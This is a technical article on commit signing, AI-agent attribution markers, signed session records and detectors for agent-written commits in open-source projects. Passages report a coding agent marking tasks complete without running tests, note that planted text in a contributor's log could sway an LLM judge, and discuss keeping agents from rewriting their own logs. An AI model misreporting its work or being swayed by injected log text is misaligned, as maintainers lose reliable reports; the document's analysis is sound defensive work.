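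The signing rate was 28.35% in security projects, 12.77% in web development, 5.95% in databases and 2.55% in machine learning. Signing became more common after GitHub introduced vigilant mode, then declined from 2023 in every field except databases, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Their method misses some signatures because a contributor's signed commits don't reach the main branch if the project squashes them.

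Mockus scanned the largest collection, the 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, a research archive of public code, and found signatures on 17.59% of them, without checking whether the signatures were valid. Of the archive's 62.6 million authors, about 49.0% had no signed commits, 50.3% had signatures only from shared keys such as GitHub's, and 0.74% had used a personal key, which Mockus defined as one that had signed for no more than 50 different author names.

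| | Holtgrave and colleagues | Sharma and Kancherla | Mockus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 50,328 that other software depends on | 60 popular ones | Public code in general |
| Commits | 25.9 million | 869,437 | 5.87 billion |
| Share of all commits signed | 15.7% | 33.27% | 17.59% |
| Share signed, without platform keys | 5.0% | 9.65% | Not reported |
| People who have signed with their own key | 4.6% of committers | 8.55% of committers | 0.74% of authors |

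The totals differ largely because projects differ in how much they do through GitHub's website. The 60 popular repositories merge a lot of work there, so GitHub signs many of their commits. About 87% of their verified commits came from the website or from bots. The gap between 4.6% and 0.74% is due more to differences in the samples. World of Code includes all kinds of public code, even homework exercises, while the other two studies cover widely used software.

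A high signing rate is therefore weak evidence about contributors. A project could reach 100% by squashing every pull request on the website, even if no contributor owned a key.

### What the rule stops

As an illustration, suppose a project with many outside contributors requires signatures and receives 1,000 commits, 59 from coding agents and 941 from people. The section on commits with no record of origin gives the source of the agents' share. Suppose also that agents sign all their commits and people sign 5% of theirs, the rate in the Holtgrave study.

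If 941 of 1,000 commits came from people who signed 5% of them, and the other 59 came from agents that signed all of them, a rule requiring signatures would block about 894 human commits and no agent commits. Agents' share would rise from 5.9% of the commits submitted to 56% of those that pass (59 of about 106).

The result depends heavily on the human signing rate, so other rates are worth trying. Sharma and Kancherla found a rate of 28.35% in security projects, and 90% might describe a team that has agreed to sign.

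| People sign | Human commits stopped | Agent commits stopped | Agents' share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 894 | 0 | 56% |
| 28.35% | 674 | 0 | 18% |
| 90% | 94 | 0 | 6.5% |

Even at 90%, agents account for a slightly larger share of the contributions that pass than of those submitted, because they sign more reliably than people do. The rule can reduce the agents' share only if they sign less often than people do.

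In June 2025, a developer writing on the blog safnet (2025) found that GitHub's Copilot agent couldn't sign its commits, and had to switch off the signing rule to accept its pull request. If all 59 agent commits in the example were unsigned, the rule would block every one of them, along with the same 894 human commits. But an agent's inability to sign is a poor filter, because the company behind the agent can add signing at any time. The next section describes how agents sign.

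The example simplifies in other ways too. The two rates come from different samples and different years. An agent on a developer's own computer may sign with the developer's key or not sign at all, depending on the settings. Some of the 941 "human" commits may also come from agents that left no marker.

The 5% figure also comes from people who didn't have to sign. If signatures were required, some would set up a key and try again, so the number of human commits lost for good would be well below 894. People who submit slop can also set up a key, or have their agent do it. The contributors most likely to give up are those with one small fix and no other reason to own a signing key.

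### Two projects that tried it

Ansible began requiring signatures in its main group of repositories on March 16, 2026, while Red Hat, the company behind it, was improving its software's security to adopt the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The rule soon blocked a release of one of the project's libraries, pylibssh. An automated job writes the library's changelog, commits it and attaches the version's tag to that commit. The job doesn't sign the commit, so GitHub refused to merge the release. Signing it afterwards would have created a new commit, while the published tag still pointed to the old one. A colleague eventually helped get the release merged.

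Maintainers then reported the same problem with jobs that update dependency lists, and with a bot whose developer had put off adding signatures for more than five years. GitHub will sign a bot's commits, but only if the bot logs in as itself and doesn't set custom author or committer names, so such jobs often need rewriting. Ansible's team said there were "more edge cases than we realised" and postponed extending the rule to its community repositories.

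The developers of OpenBao, a program for storing passwords and other secrets, decided to stop requiring signatures from everyone. According to OpenBao's *Discontinue enforcing signed commits*, newcomers struggled to set up signing, and squash merges replaced their signatures with GitHub's anyway. The developers had no way of checking who owned a key, so they couldn't tell from a valid signature whether somebody had taken over the contributor's account. They also worried that old commits would lose their "Verified" label if a contributor deleted a key, but GitHub now keeps the label.

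OpenBao still requires signatures from its core maintainers. Because a branch rule applies to every commit that reaches the branch, the proposal replaces it with an automated job that checks only the maintainers' commits. Neither project has published figures on how many contributors the rule deterred.

### When to turn it on

Requiring signatures suits a small team whose members know each other. The UK's Ministry of Justice requires its staff to sign everything they push to protected branches, according to its *Signed Commits Enforcement*. An employer can help each person set up a key once, and can ask a colleague about any commit that fails the check. With a signing rate of at least 90%, the rule blocks few legitimate commits, and an unsigned one is unusual enough to investigate.

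Holtgrave and colleagues see less risk in projects whose developers all know each other, and suggest that widely used projects with unknown contributors should consider enforcing signatures. They are right that impersonation is a bigger danger in those projects. But GitHub's setting for requiring signatures accepts a key from any account, so it gives a project little protection against strangers unless the project also checks its own list of trusted keys.

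A project can add that check with a short script that runs on every pull request. It assumes that contributors sign with SSH and that the list is in a file called `allowed_signers` on the main branch:

```
git show origin/main:allowed_signers > /tmp/signers
git config gpg.ssh.allowedSignersFile /tmp/signers
for commit in $(git rev-list origin/main..$PR_HEAD); do
  git verify-commit $commit || exit 1
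done
```

`PR_HEAD` stands for the latest commit in the pull request. The script stops with an error at the first commit whose key isn't on the list. GitHub can block merging until the script succeeds, and the administrator can specify which app has to report the result, so that no other program can report a pass. The job has to use the script from the main branch, because a contributor could edit the copy in the pull request. The job also shouldn't run any of the contributor's code. The check runs before the merge, so squashing the commits later can't hide an unsigned one.

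With this check, Dana can't contribute until a maintainer adds Dana's key. That is reasonable for a project that wants strangers to introduce themselves first, but a serious obstacle for one that relies on small fixes from occasional contributors. An open project that relies on such fixes can require signatures only from the people who can merge, as OpenBao did. Dana's commit then needs no signature. The maintainer reviews it and merges it on their own computer with `git merge --no-ff -S`, which signs the merge commit with a key the project knows.

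## Recording that an AI agent wrote the code

A maintainer's signature on a merge shows who accepted the code, but not whether a coding agent wrote it. Although nothing in a commit can prove that a human wrote the code, an agent's software can record that the agent took part. This record is useful even to projects that welcome AI. If someone later discovers that a tool was inserting insecure code, the project can look up the commits that involved it.

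These records range from a line of plain text to a signed account of everything the agent did. Signed records are harder to forge, but every kind depends on someone choosing to create it and leave it in place.

### Co-author lines

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, commits a change for Dana, it ends the commit message with a line such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5`, followed by an email address. Other tools leave similar markers. The tools' settings determine whether a marker appears.

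| Tool | Marker | How to get rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Co-Authored-By`, with the model's name | Put `"attribution": false` in the settings |
| Cursor, in the editor | `Made-with: Cursor` | Turn off a switch in the settings |
| Cursor, on the command line | `Made-with: Cursor` | Edit a separate settings file |
| Cursor's cloud agent | "Cursor Agent" as the author, with the user as co-author | No setting, but a script can remove it |
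| Visual Studio Code | `Co-authored-by: Copilot` | Off by default |

The instructions for the Claude Code setting come from the blog VelvetShark, which updated them in November 2026. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can replace the line with any text. The Cursor entries come from replies on the company's support forum. In the thread *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, a user had turned the marker off but still found "Cursor Agent" on commits. The switch affects only agents on the user's own computer, according to the reply, which suggested a script to remove the name. According to another thread, *Attribution settings not working*, a bug keeps the marker on for people who run Cursor inside certain other editors, even if they turn it off.

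A marker can also appear on code written without AI. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that on April 16, 2026, Microsoft changed the default for AI co-author lines in its code editor, Visual Studio Code, from `off` to `all`. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that developers then found Copilot listed as co-author of commits for which they hadn't used it. One user worried about seeming to use an AI tool that their employer hadn't approved. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. A maintainer who finds a Copilot line from that period should ask the contributor about it before closing a pull request.

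A project can encourage contributors to keep the marker by including a settings file in its repository, which Claude Code applies for anyone working in a copy. This file takes precedence over Dana's general settings. If the attribution setting follows this rule, the project could restore the marker for people who turned it off and forgot. Dana could still override the project's file with a local one. Only an employer's managed settings are beyond a user's control, and a volunteer project cannot impose those.

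### How many contributions carry a marker

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, searched 23,237 pull requests in 48 GitHub projects for explicit signs of AI use, such as a co-author line, an agent's account or the contributor's own statement. Their data end in mid-June 2026. They found such signs in 1,945 pull requests (8.4%), or 7.0% counting only the clearest signs. They deliberately picked a varied set of projects, including many that build AI tools, so these percentages aren't estimates for GitHub as a whole.

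ClickHouse alone accounts for 342 of the 1,945. Its share was 68.8%, and without it the overall figure falls from 8.4% to 7.0%. ClickHouse is also the project that tells contributors they needn't mention AI. Many of its markers are the standard lines that Claude Code adds, so the most likely explanation is that contributors leave the default on because nobody there minds. A project that rejects AI-written work gives its contributors a reason to turn the marker off, so its count could be low for that reason alone.

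In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) examined 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in a research collection that sorts pull requests partly by the account that opened them. Of these, 334 (5.0%) contained explicit evidence of an AI tool, such as a co-author line naming one or a link to an agent's session. The other 6,284 may also have involved AI without leaving such a marker.

Both counts depended on a careful choice of search terms. In the Gao study, 40.2% of pull requests contained AI-related words, largely because some of the projects make AI software. In Ghaleb's collection, 14.7% of the human pull requests had ordinary co-author lines or sign-offs, and counting those would have tripled the result. A project that writes its own search should look for the tools' email addresses as well as their names, since Claude and Devin are also first names.

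### Agents with their own accounts

Some agents, such as GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Cognition's Devin, run on their maker's servers and open pull requests from their own accounts. A pull request from the Copilot account shows that Copilot was involved. This is better evidence than a line of text, because GitHub requires the account to log in.

The method misses agents that developers run themselves. Pull requests written with Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex come from the developer's own account, as do most of those written with Cursor, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). These pull requests may still contain other traces, such as branch names that start with `codex/` and labels that some agents attach (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026), although a developer can rename a branch in a few seconds.

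The account that opened a pull request doesn't prove who made each commit in it. In June 2025 the developer behind safnet downloaded a repository Copilot had worked on, copied the name and email address from one of Copilot's commits, and used them as the author of a new commit. On GitHub the new commit looked like Copilot's work. The only visible difference from a signed commit was the missing "Verified" label, which Copilot's real commits also lacked at the time.

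Since April 2026, Copilot's cloud agent has signed all its commits, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*. GitHub labels these commits "Verified" and allows them on branches that require signatures. A commit like safnet's would now stand out because it has no signature. Signing protects projects that give Copilot's commits special treatment, such as a lighter review for small fixes. It also prevents people from blaming Copilot for their own malicious code.

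The label alone isn't quite enough. Somebody could still name Copilot as the author and sign as themselves, because GitHub checks only the committer's address. The maintainer should look at who the committer is and which key made the signature:

```
git log --format='%h | author %an | committer %cn | key %GK' origin/main..$PR_HEAD
```

Comparing the output with one commit that Copilot certainly made will expose this trick.

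The agent's signature does not help detect hidden AI use. If Dana asks Copilot for a fix, copies the changed lines and commits them as Dana, the new commit has neither Copilot's name nor its signature.

Copilot's commits also list the person who gave it the task as co-author and include an `Agent-Logs-Url` line, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. The line links to the session log, where a reviewer can look up why Copilot made a change. The signature covers the link, which is part of the commit message, but not the log itself, which is stored on GitHub's servers. If the log changed or disappeared, the commit would still verify.

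### Signed records of a session

To protect the log too, somebody has to sign a statement that includes its digest. A widely used format for such statements comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps in producing software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies an item by its digest, and a "predicate", which contains claims about that item. Another field gives the predicate's type, which indicates what claims it should contain.

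SLSA provenance, an established use of the format, describes how a package was built. When the project releases a version that includes Dana's fix, its build system can sign a statement linking the digest of the release file to the source code and build process. Users can then check that the file came from the project's code, but the statement does not record how that code was written.

Agent Trace, a draft format published in January 2026, links ranges of lines in a file to the tool, model and conversation that produced them. Git AI, an open-source tool, already offers something similar. Git's `blame` command lists who last changed each line of a file, and Git AI's version shows an agent's name and session number next to the lines that agent wrote.

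Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, proposed a signed in-toto statement about all the agent sessions behind one commit. They work for JFrog, which sells software for storing packages, and their design keeps the logs and statements in a registry of that kind. For Dana's date parser fix, the statement could look like this (the values are invented and the web addresses shortened):

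```
{
  "_type": "…/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{ "uri": "…/commit/9b27d4…",
                "digest": { "gitCommit": "9b27d4…" } }],
  "predicateType": "…/agentic-process/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "processType": "code-development",
    "providers": [{
      "harness": { "name": "example-editor", "version": "3.5" },
      "languageModels": [{ "resolved": "example-model-20260701" }] }],
    "sessionsLogs": [{ "uri": "…/logs/a41c.json",
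                       "digest": { "sha256": "5d0e…" } }],
    "custom": {
      "baseCommit": { "gitCommit": "a71e08…" },
      "requirements": [{ "issue": "…/issues/212" }] },
    "result": "COMPLETED",
    "owner": "dana@example.org",
    "reviewers": ["dana@example.org"],
    "startTimestamp": "2026-12-01T10:02:00Z",
    "endTimestamp": "2026-12-01T10:30:00Z"
  },
  "createdAt": "2026-12-01T10:30:20Z",
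  "createdBy": "agent-runtime-tool"
}
```

The "harness" is the program, such as an editor with a built-in agent, that runs the model and gives it tools. Optional fields can record the tools the agent used, the guidelines it received and a summary of the work.

A project's script would first check the signature against a list of approved signers. It could then test the fields one at a time.

| Field | What it holds | What a script can test |
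|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The ID of Dana's commit | It matches the commit in the pull request |
| `predicateType`, `processType` | The kind of record | It is the kind that the project expects |
| `providers` | The harness and the model | Both are on the project's list of permitted tools |
| `sessionsLogs` | The address and digest of each log | The downloaded log has this digest |
| `baseCommit` | The commit that Dana started from | It matches the commit's `parent` line |
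| `requirements` | The issue that the fix addresses | The issue exists and a maintainer has accepted it |
| `result` | How the work ended | The value is `COMPLETED` |
| `owner`, `reviewers` | The accountable person and whoever reviewed the work | Both contain a name, and the owner matches the sign-off |
| The timestamps | When the work started and ended | The end is later than the start |

The script has to report a failure if a commit has no statement. GitHub treats a required check that ends as "skipped" or "neutral" as passed, so a script that skips these commits would allow them all to pass.

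Some checks, such as whether the agent kept to the issue or followed the project's guidelines, need more than a comparison of fields. In Kainan and Hershman's design, a language model can read the logs, compare them with a written policy and sign a second statement with its verdict. This is risky for a stranger's pull request, because the stranger supplies the log and could plant text in it to sway the verdict.

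Passing all these tests is only weak evidence that the claims are true. In the example, Dana is both owner and reviewer, and the published example of a developer working with an agent also names one person in both fields. A script can confirm that the `reviewers` field contains a name, but not that this person read the forty lines.

Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the log is complete or accurate. Their own example log, which they present as an illustration and not a real capture, accidentally contains an error. It describes an agent writing a file that limits how often people can call a web service, but the digest it gives for the finished file is that of an empty file. A signature on a real log with this mistake would still be valid.

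The design therefore depends on the program that collects the logs. Kainan and Hershman want the signing key and the stored logs kept out of the agent's reach, so that the agent can't rewrite its own history. A company can arrange this on computers it manages. Its main worry is that the agent might misbehave, and its developers have little reason to help the agent hide that. But when a stranger like Dana sends a maintainer a pull request, the program runs on Dana's computer, where Dana can leave out a session, edit a log before it is signed, or not install the program at all. The proposal would work for agents that a project runs itself, but it does much less against strangers. Kainan and Hershman have not reported trying it.

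Timing is a further difficulty, because the statement names one exact commit, and rebasing or squashing creates a different one. Kainan and Hershman advise companies to make the statement once the commit has reached the main branch, because developers often rewrite their local history. A maintainer who wants to see the record before deciding whether to merge would have to accept a statement about the contributor's own commit, then use an ordinary merge to keep that commit in the history.

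### What the logs would reveal

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions with a coding agent from April to October 2026. The sessions contained 102,233 records and 20,577 tool uses, or about 2,270 records and 460 tool uses per session, on average. Reading an average session would take far longer than reviewing Dana's forty lines.

A log is more useful when a program searches it for something specific, such as whether anybody tested the code. In these sessions, the agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code. For 186 of them (57.8%), the log shows no test or other check between the edit and marking the item complete. A program found these cases, and Khan and K S estimate from a hand-checked sample that it was right 83% to 97% of the time, depending on the category. A maintainer with access to the log could ask Dana why nobody ran the tests. Of the 3,548 file changes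 the agent requested, 40 never succeeded, so a log that recorded only requests would list changes that never happened.

It can also be hard to tell which sessions contributed to a commit. When one session picked up files from another, the median gap between them was 8.8 days. Khan and K S tested a simple rule that links sessions less than ten minutes apart, and it found only 6 of 24 linked pairs. A signed record that names only the last session could therefore omit the session in which the agent wrote most of the code.

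Publishing the logs can also expose secrets. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. Much of it may be harmless, but 208 matches were almost certainly copies of five real access tokens. An agent's log includes the configuration files it reads and the output of the commands it runs, so a contributor who uploads a raw log to satisfy a project's rule could give away the key to their employer's servers. Digests partly solve this problem, since Dana can publish the signed statement and keep the log private until a maintainer has a reason to ask for it.

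Gao and colleagues would leave prompts and reasoning out of the record. A project would publish a file stating how risky each part of its code is and what evidence a change to that part needs, such as test results and a person's confirmation. Contributors would submit only that evidence. In a trial with 15 participants, reviewers who had these materials identified the risk level the project had assigned in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 for those who had only the usual description and test output. The materials included a summary of the risk, so the result mostly shows that reviewers use such information when they have it. It doesn't show that they made better decisions about which code to accept.

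### Signatures from the AI provider

If the contributor's computer can't be trusted to report how the code was written, the company that runs the model could report it instead. Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, argued for something like this in January 2026, according to *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026) by Continue, a company that makes AI coding tools.

Hashimoto wants to trace every changed line to a complete, public history, including the prompts. He thinks reading the session would show whether its author had real expertise or was producing slop. In a discussion about Git notes, which attach text to a commit without changing it, he pointed out that people can tamper with commit metadata. He would like the agent to attest, "via signing or some other mechanism", that nobody has tampered with the prompt. He would also accept a web link to a session on the provider's site, since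 he is willing to trust the provider. Copilot's log links come close to this second option, but only for work done by GitHub's cloud agent.

According to Continue, a full version would require AI providers to sign their output, Git to store the extra information, and platforms such as GitHub to display it. Developers might also need hardware devices.

1. The provider signs the digests of Dana's prompt and of the model's answer, along with the name of the model and the time.
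2. Dana's editor keeps this statement and tracks which lines of the file came from the answer.
3. Git stores the statement with the commit, in a form that survives a rebase.
4. The maintainer's software gets the provider's public key, checks the signature, and shows which lines it covers.

The second step is difficult because code may be edited before it is committed. If Dana renames a variable that appears on six of the forty lines, the digest of the whole answer no longer matches anything in the commit. If the provider signed each line separately, the other 34 lines would still match, but many lines of code are so short and common that they would also match code from elsewhere. An automatic formatter could change all forty lines. The safest method would be to publish the whole answer and every later edit, but readers would then again have to trust Dana's editor to record the edits correctly.

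An agent sends the provider large parts of the files it is working on, so a complete prompt history could include an employer's private code. A contributor who runs a model on their own computer has no provider to sign for them.

Provider signatures also wouldn't give Hashimoto the evidence of expertise that he wants. Dana could get a fix from a careless one-line prompt, open a new session, paste in the finished code and write a thoughtful-sounding request that leads the model to return the same code. The provider would truthfully sign the second session, and Dana would submit only that one. Dana could also run ten sessions and submit only the best. The signature would prove that the conversation took place, but not that it was the only one or that the code was first written in it.

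Continue's author thinks the real solution is years away and has built a small demonstration, Leeroy, which adds the AI tool's name, its model and the prompts to the commit message. Only Dana can sign this information, by signing the commit, and the author says users can lie about it.

### What a project can ask for

Projects can search for markers now, with a few lines in the same automated job that checks signatures:

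```
git log --format='author: %an%n%B' origin/main..$PR_HEAD |
  grep -iE '^author: (copilot|cursor agent)|^agent-logs-url:|^made-with: cursor|^co-authored-by:.*(anthropic|cursor|copilot)'
```

This prints the lines that contain one of the common markers. If a project's commit messages include an `AI-use` line, its maintainers can ask about any commit that declares `none` but has a marker. If there is no marker, the maintainer can't tell whether Dana used no AI, changed a setting, or pasted the code from a browser.

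Horikawa and colleagues recommend that maintainers who need to know which commits an agent wrote require contributors to disclose it, and use an automated job to check for the disclosure line. They also want the makers of coding agents to put attribution in signed commit metadata, where it would be harder to lose than a line of text. This would help contributors who are willing to disclose but lose the marker by accident, for instance by rewriting the message while squashing commits.

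A project has more control over the agents it runs. It can require each one to use its own account, sign its commits and keep its logs, and it can refuse unsigned commits in that agent's name. A missing record is then informative, because the project knows its own agents always make one. The project can't know this about outside contributors, so it should use a marker only to decide what to ask in review. If maintainers close pull requests as soon as they see one, contributors will learn to put `"attribution": false` in their settings.

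## Judging commits that carry no record of origin

A contributor to open-tv, an app for watching internet television, submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of its commits carried a marker from an AI tool. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. Horikawa and colleagues, who describe the dispute, conclude that the available evidence doesn't settle it.

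The maintainer had good reason to refuse the pull request, whoever wrote the code. On the project's page, *Fred TV (Formerly Open TV)*, Fredolx reports having built the app alone and without pay for two years. The typical human commit in the Horikawa collection changes 21 lines, and this pull request added about 400 times as many. But the maintainer's stated reason was AI use, which could be judged only from the content.

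Some projects make such judgments openly. Brethorst (2025), writing for the Open Transit Software Foundation, reserves the right to close any pull request that "looks or feels" AI-generated, and declines to debate whether it really was. A volunteer project can reasonably refuse to argue, but Brethorst also advises AI users to delete redundant comments and make the result look like their own code, which removes the signs that the rule depends on.

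Developers often misjudge whether a machine wrote a piece of code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognize machine-written code without help. They saw only short fragments, and a whole pull request gives a reviewer more evidence. Several research groups have studied whether software can do better.

### Detectors tested on 7.8 million commits

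The Horikawa study comes closest to the maintainer's situation. The researchers took GitHub projects with at least 100 stars and at least one pull request from a coding agent, and kept 1,226 that had been active since before AI assistants existed. From these they collected 7,837,946 commits in three 15-month periods. The first period ended in June 2021, before AI assistants, and the second ended in December 2024, before coding agents were common. The third ran from June 2025 to August 2026.

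The study identified agent commits by the author account for Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules, and by the co-author line for Claude Code. It left out OpenAI's Codex because these rules don't identify its commits. This gave 169,761 agent commits from the last period, 83% of them by Claude Code. After removing known bots, the study counted the other 2,654,096 commits from that period as human. That label means only that a commit had no recognized marker, so a commit with code pasted from a chatbot could count as human.

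The researchers then masked the markers. They deleted every line that contained an attribution, a link to a tool or a tool's standard template, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. The detectors had to work with what was left, in projects they hadn't trained on. They were of four kinds:

- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used 32 measurements of each commit, such as the length of the message and the number of changed lines per file. Two similar programs did about equally well.
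- TF-IDF counts the words in the message and the code and gives more weight to rare ones. A simple statistical model then turns the counts into a score.
- CodeBERT, a neural network trained on code, turns the text into a list of numbers for a similar model to score.
- Two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, scored commits without special training. Sol also did so with 16 labeled examples in its instructions.

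The main measure is the ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Suppose a detector gives two agent commits the scores 90 and 40, and three human commits the scores 60, 30 and 20. The agent commit scores higher in five of the six agent-human pairs, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

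A maintainer also has to choose a score above which to flag a commit. Precision is the share of flagged commits that agents made, and recall is the share of agent commits that get flagged.

| Detector | Tested on | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, message and code | 2.7 million commits | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
| TF-IDF, message only | 2.7 million commits | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
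| XGBoost | 2.7 million commits | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |
| TF-IDF, code only | 2.7 million commits | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |
| CodeBERT, message only | Sample of 4,000 | 0.852 | 16.9% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol with examples | Sample of 4,000 | 0.802 | 14.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Sample of 4,000 | 0.664 | 10.6% | 56.4% |
| CodeBERT, code only | Sample of 4,000 | 0.589 | 6.3% | 90.6% |

Agents wrote half of the commits in the sample but only 5.9% of those in the large test, so the researchers recalculated the sample's precision figures for the lower share. The sample was also harder, and TF-IDF reached only 0.799 on it, so CodeBERT may be the better method. Flagging commits at random would give a precision of 5.9%, and CodeBERT did little better when it had only the code.

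### Why long messages give agents away

Adding the code to the message didn't improve TF-IDF's ROC AUC, because agents differ from people mostly in how they describe a change. In the typical project, the median commit message is 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for people. Dana's "Fix off-by-one error in date parser" has six. An agent can write several paragraphs without effort, while a person who has just fixed one line usually wants to move on. Ghaleb suggests that agents' code is harder to recognize because their makers have optimized them to write conventional code.

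Most of the other measurements were unnecessary. XGBoost reached 0.792 with all 32 measurements, while a detector that used only the number of words in the message, the number of changed lines and the number of changed files reached 0.789. Without the message measurements, XGBoost fell to 0.645.

To control for size, the researchers paired each agent commit with a human one from the same project, month and programming language, with a message and a change of similar size. On these pairs, XGBoost's ROC AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot was easier to recognize, at 0.692 with XGBoost and 0.737 with TF-IDF. Using the code alone, TF-IDF reached 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot.

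A detector like this is unfair to people who explain their work thoroughly, and it is easy to evade. Dana could tell the agent to write one-line messages, or put that instruction in a settings file once. The difference is also shrinking because people's own commit messages have grown longer since 2021, perhaps with AI tools now writing some of them. The researchers found it easier to distinguish agents' commits from human ones made before December 2024 than from recent ones.

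### New agents and later months

A detector will encounter agents that didn't exist when it was trained. To simulate this, the researchers left one agent at a time out of the training data, along with every project in which it appeared. With Claude Code left out, TF-IDF could barely recognize its commits (0.524). XGBoost reached 0.702, but at the cutoff chosen for the known agents it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. For Copilot, TF-IDF reached 0.630 and XGBoost 0.706. XGBoost ranked Cursor, Devin and Jules well, at 0.893 or higher, but those three together had only 1,548 commits.

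Performance also changes over time. The researchers trained XGBoost on June 2025 alone and tested it on each later month. For Copilot, the ROC AUC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August, although the detector had not changed. They suspect that Copilot's templates were responsible. Its messages often contain the line "Initial plan", a by-product of how it works. The share of messages with that line fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and then rose again.

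Retraining helps with some agents. TF-IDF trained on data from June 2025 scored 0.631 for Claude Code in August 2026, and 0.801 when trained on all the months up to July. More training data didn't clearly help with Copilot. A project that ran its own detector would need a steady supply of correctly labeled commits to keep it current, and those labels would come from the markers.

### What the best detector does with 1,000 commits

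ROC AUC does not account for how rare agent commits are, so a score of 0.859 can be misleading. The earlier example of 1,000 commits, 59 by agents and 941 by people, uses the agents' share in the large test, 5.9%. Suppose the project in that example runs its commits through TF-IDF, the detector with the highest precision.

1. The detector catches 49.7% of the 59, or about 29.
2. Only 33.2% of the commits it flags are by agents, so it flags about 29 ÷ 0.332 = 88.
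3. The other 59 flagged commits are by people. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number of agent commits.)

A maintainer who rejected every flagged commit would reject two human commits for every agent commit and still accept 30 agent commits. If each flagged human commit came from a different contributor, the project would wrongly accuse 59 people.

The detector wrongly flags only 6.3% of human commits. That small percentage produces so many false alarms because there are 16 times as many human commits as agent ones. With the same error rates, the result depends on how many commits agents make:

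| Agents' share of 1,000 commits | Agent commits caught | Human commits flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 62 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 29 | 59 | 33% |
| 20% | 99 | 50 | 66% |
| 50% | 249 | 31 | 89% |

Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8% over the months of the study. XGBoost's precision for Claude Code rose with it, from 2.8% to 32%, although the model's ability to tell Claude Code commits from others stayed about the same.

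Some of the 59 people may have used AI without leaving a marker, in which case the flag was right and the label was wrong. The researchers can't tell which way such mistakes skew their results. But every agent commit in the test had a marker until the researchers masked it, so a plain text search would have found all 59 without accusing anybody. A maintainer needs a detector only for commits whose authors left no marker or removed it, and nobody knows how common those are. People who remove markers on purpose may also shorten their commit messages.

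Papers on detectors often report a weighted F1 score instead. F1 combines precision and recall, and the weighted version averages the F1 scores for agent and human commits, weighted by the number of each. TF-IDF's weighted F1 on the large test was 0.919. A program that labeled every commit human would score about 0.91, so TF-IDF's score is almost no evidence that it can catch agents.

### Telling one agent from another

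In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (January 2026), Ghaleb trained an XGBoost classifier on 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The classifier identified which agent wrote a pull request with an F1 score of 97.2%.

All 33,580 pull requests came from five agents, so the program only had to decide which agent wrote each one. If given a human pull request, it would still name one of the five. Almost two-thirds of the pull requests were by Codex, which was easy to recognize. The program correctly identified only 57% of those by Claude Code, the rarest of the five, and mistook most of the rest for Devin's. Ghaleb suggested that maintainers could use such models to flag likely AI-generated pull requests, but the test didn't measure whether they can tell these from human ones.

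Ghaleb's next study, on a system called AgenTag, did compare agents with people. AgenTag's F1 was 0.89 on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. Using only the title and description, it scored 0.85, or 0.81 on projects outside the training data. Using only the code, it scored 0.65, so here too the descriptions mattered most.

A detector has higher precision when tested on equal numbers of human and agent pull requests than when agent pull requests are rarer. Suppose an F1 of 0.89 means that AgenTag catches 89% of agent pull requests and wrongly flags 11% of human ones. Among 1,000 pull requests, 59 of them by agents, it would flag about 156, of which 53 would be by agents. Its precision would be 34%, about the same as TF-IDF achieved on commits.

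AgenTag did detect real signs of agent authorship, though. Of the "human" pull requests, 5.0% contain a marker of agent use. AgenTag had no access to these markers, yet 39.1% of the 87 "human" pull requests it scored above 0.9 had one. No one knows how many of the other 53 were also by agents.

AgenTag also corrected the January study of how agents write, which had reported that Codex stood out for its multi-line commit messages. Codex actually stood out for its very short ones. The January study's measure showed which features mattered, but not in which direction. Ghaleb also found that a co-author line turns a one-line message into a multi-line one, so a program can easily mistake a tool's marker for its writing style.

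Ghaleb also tested AgenTag on agents that were not in its training data. It distinguished them from the known agents with a ROC AUC of 0.84, which Ghaleb considers good enough for "triage rather than adjudication".

### Watermarks in the code

Detectors look for habits that agents happen to have, whereas a watermark is a hidden pattern deliberately added to the output so that a program given the pattern can find it later. Unlike a marker in the commit message, a watermark is part of the code, so it is still there if a contributor copies forty lines from a chatbot.

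*PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) hides a pattern in the first letters of variable and function names. Programmers can choose these names fairly freely, since a variable called `total` works just as well if it is called `count`.

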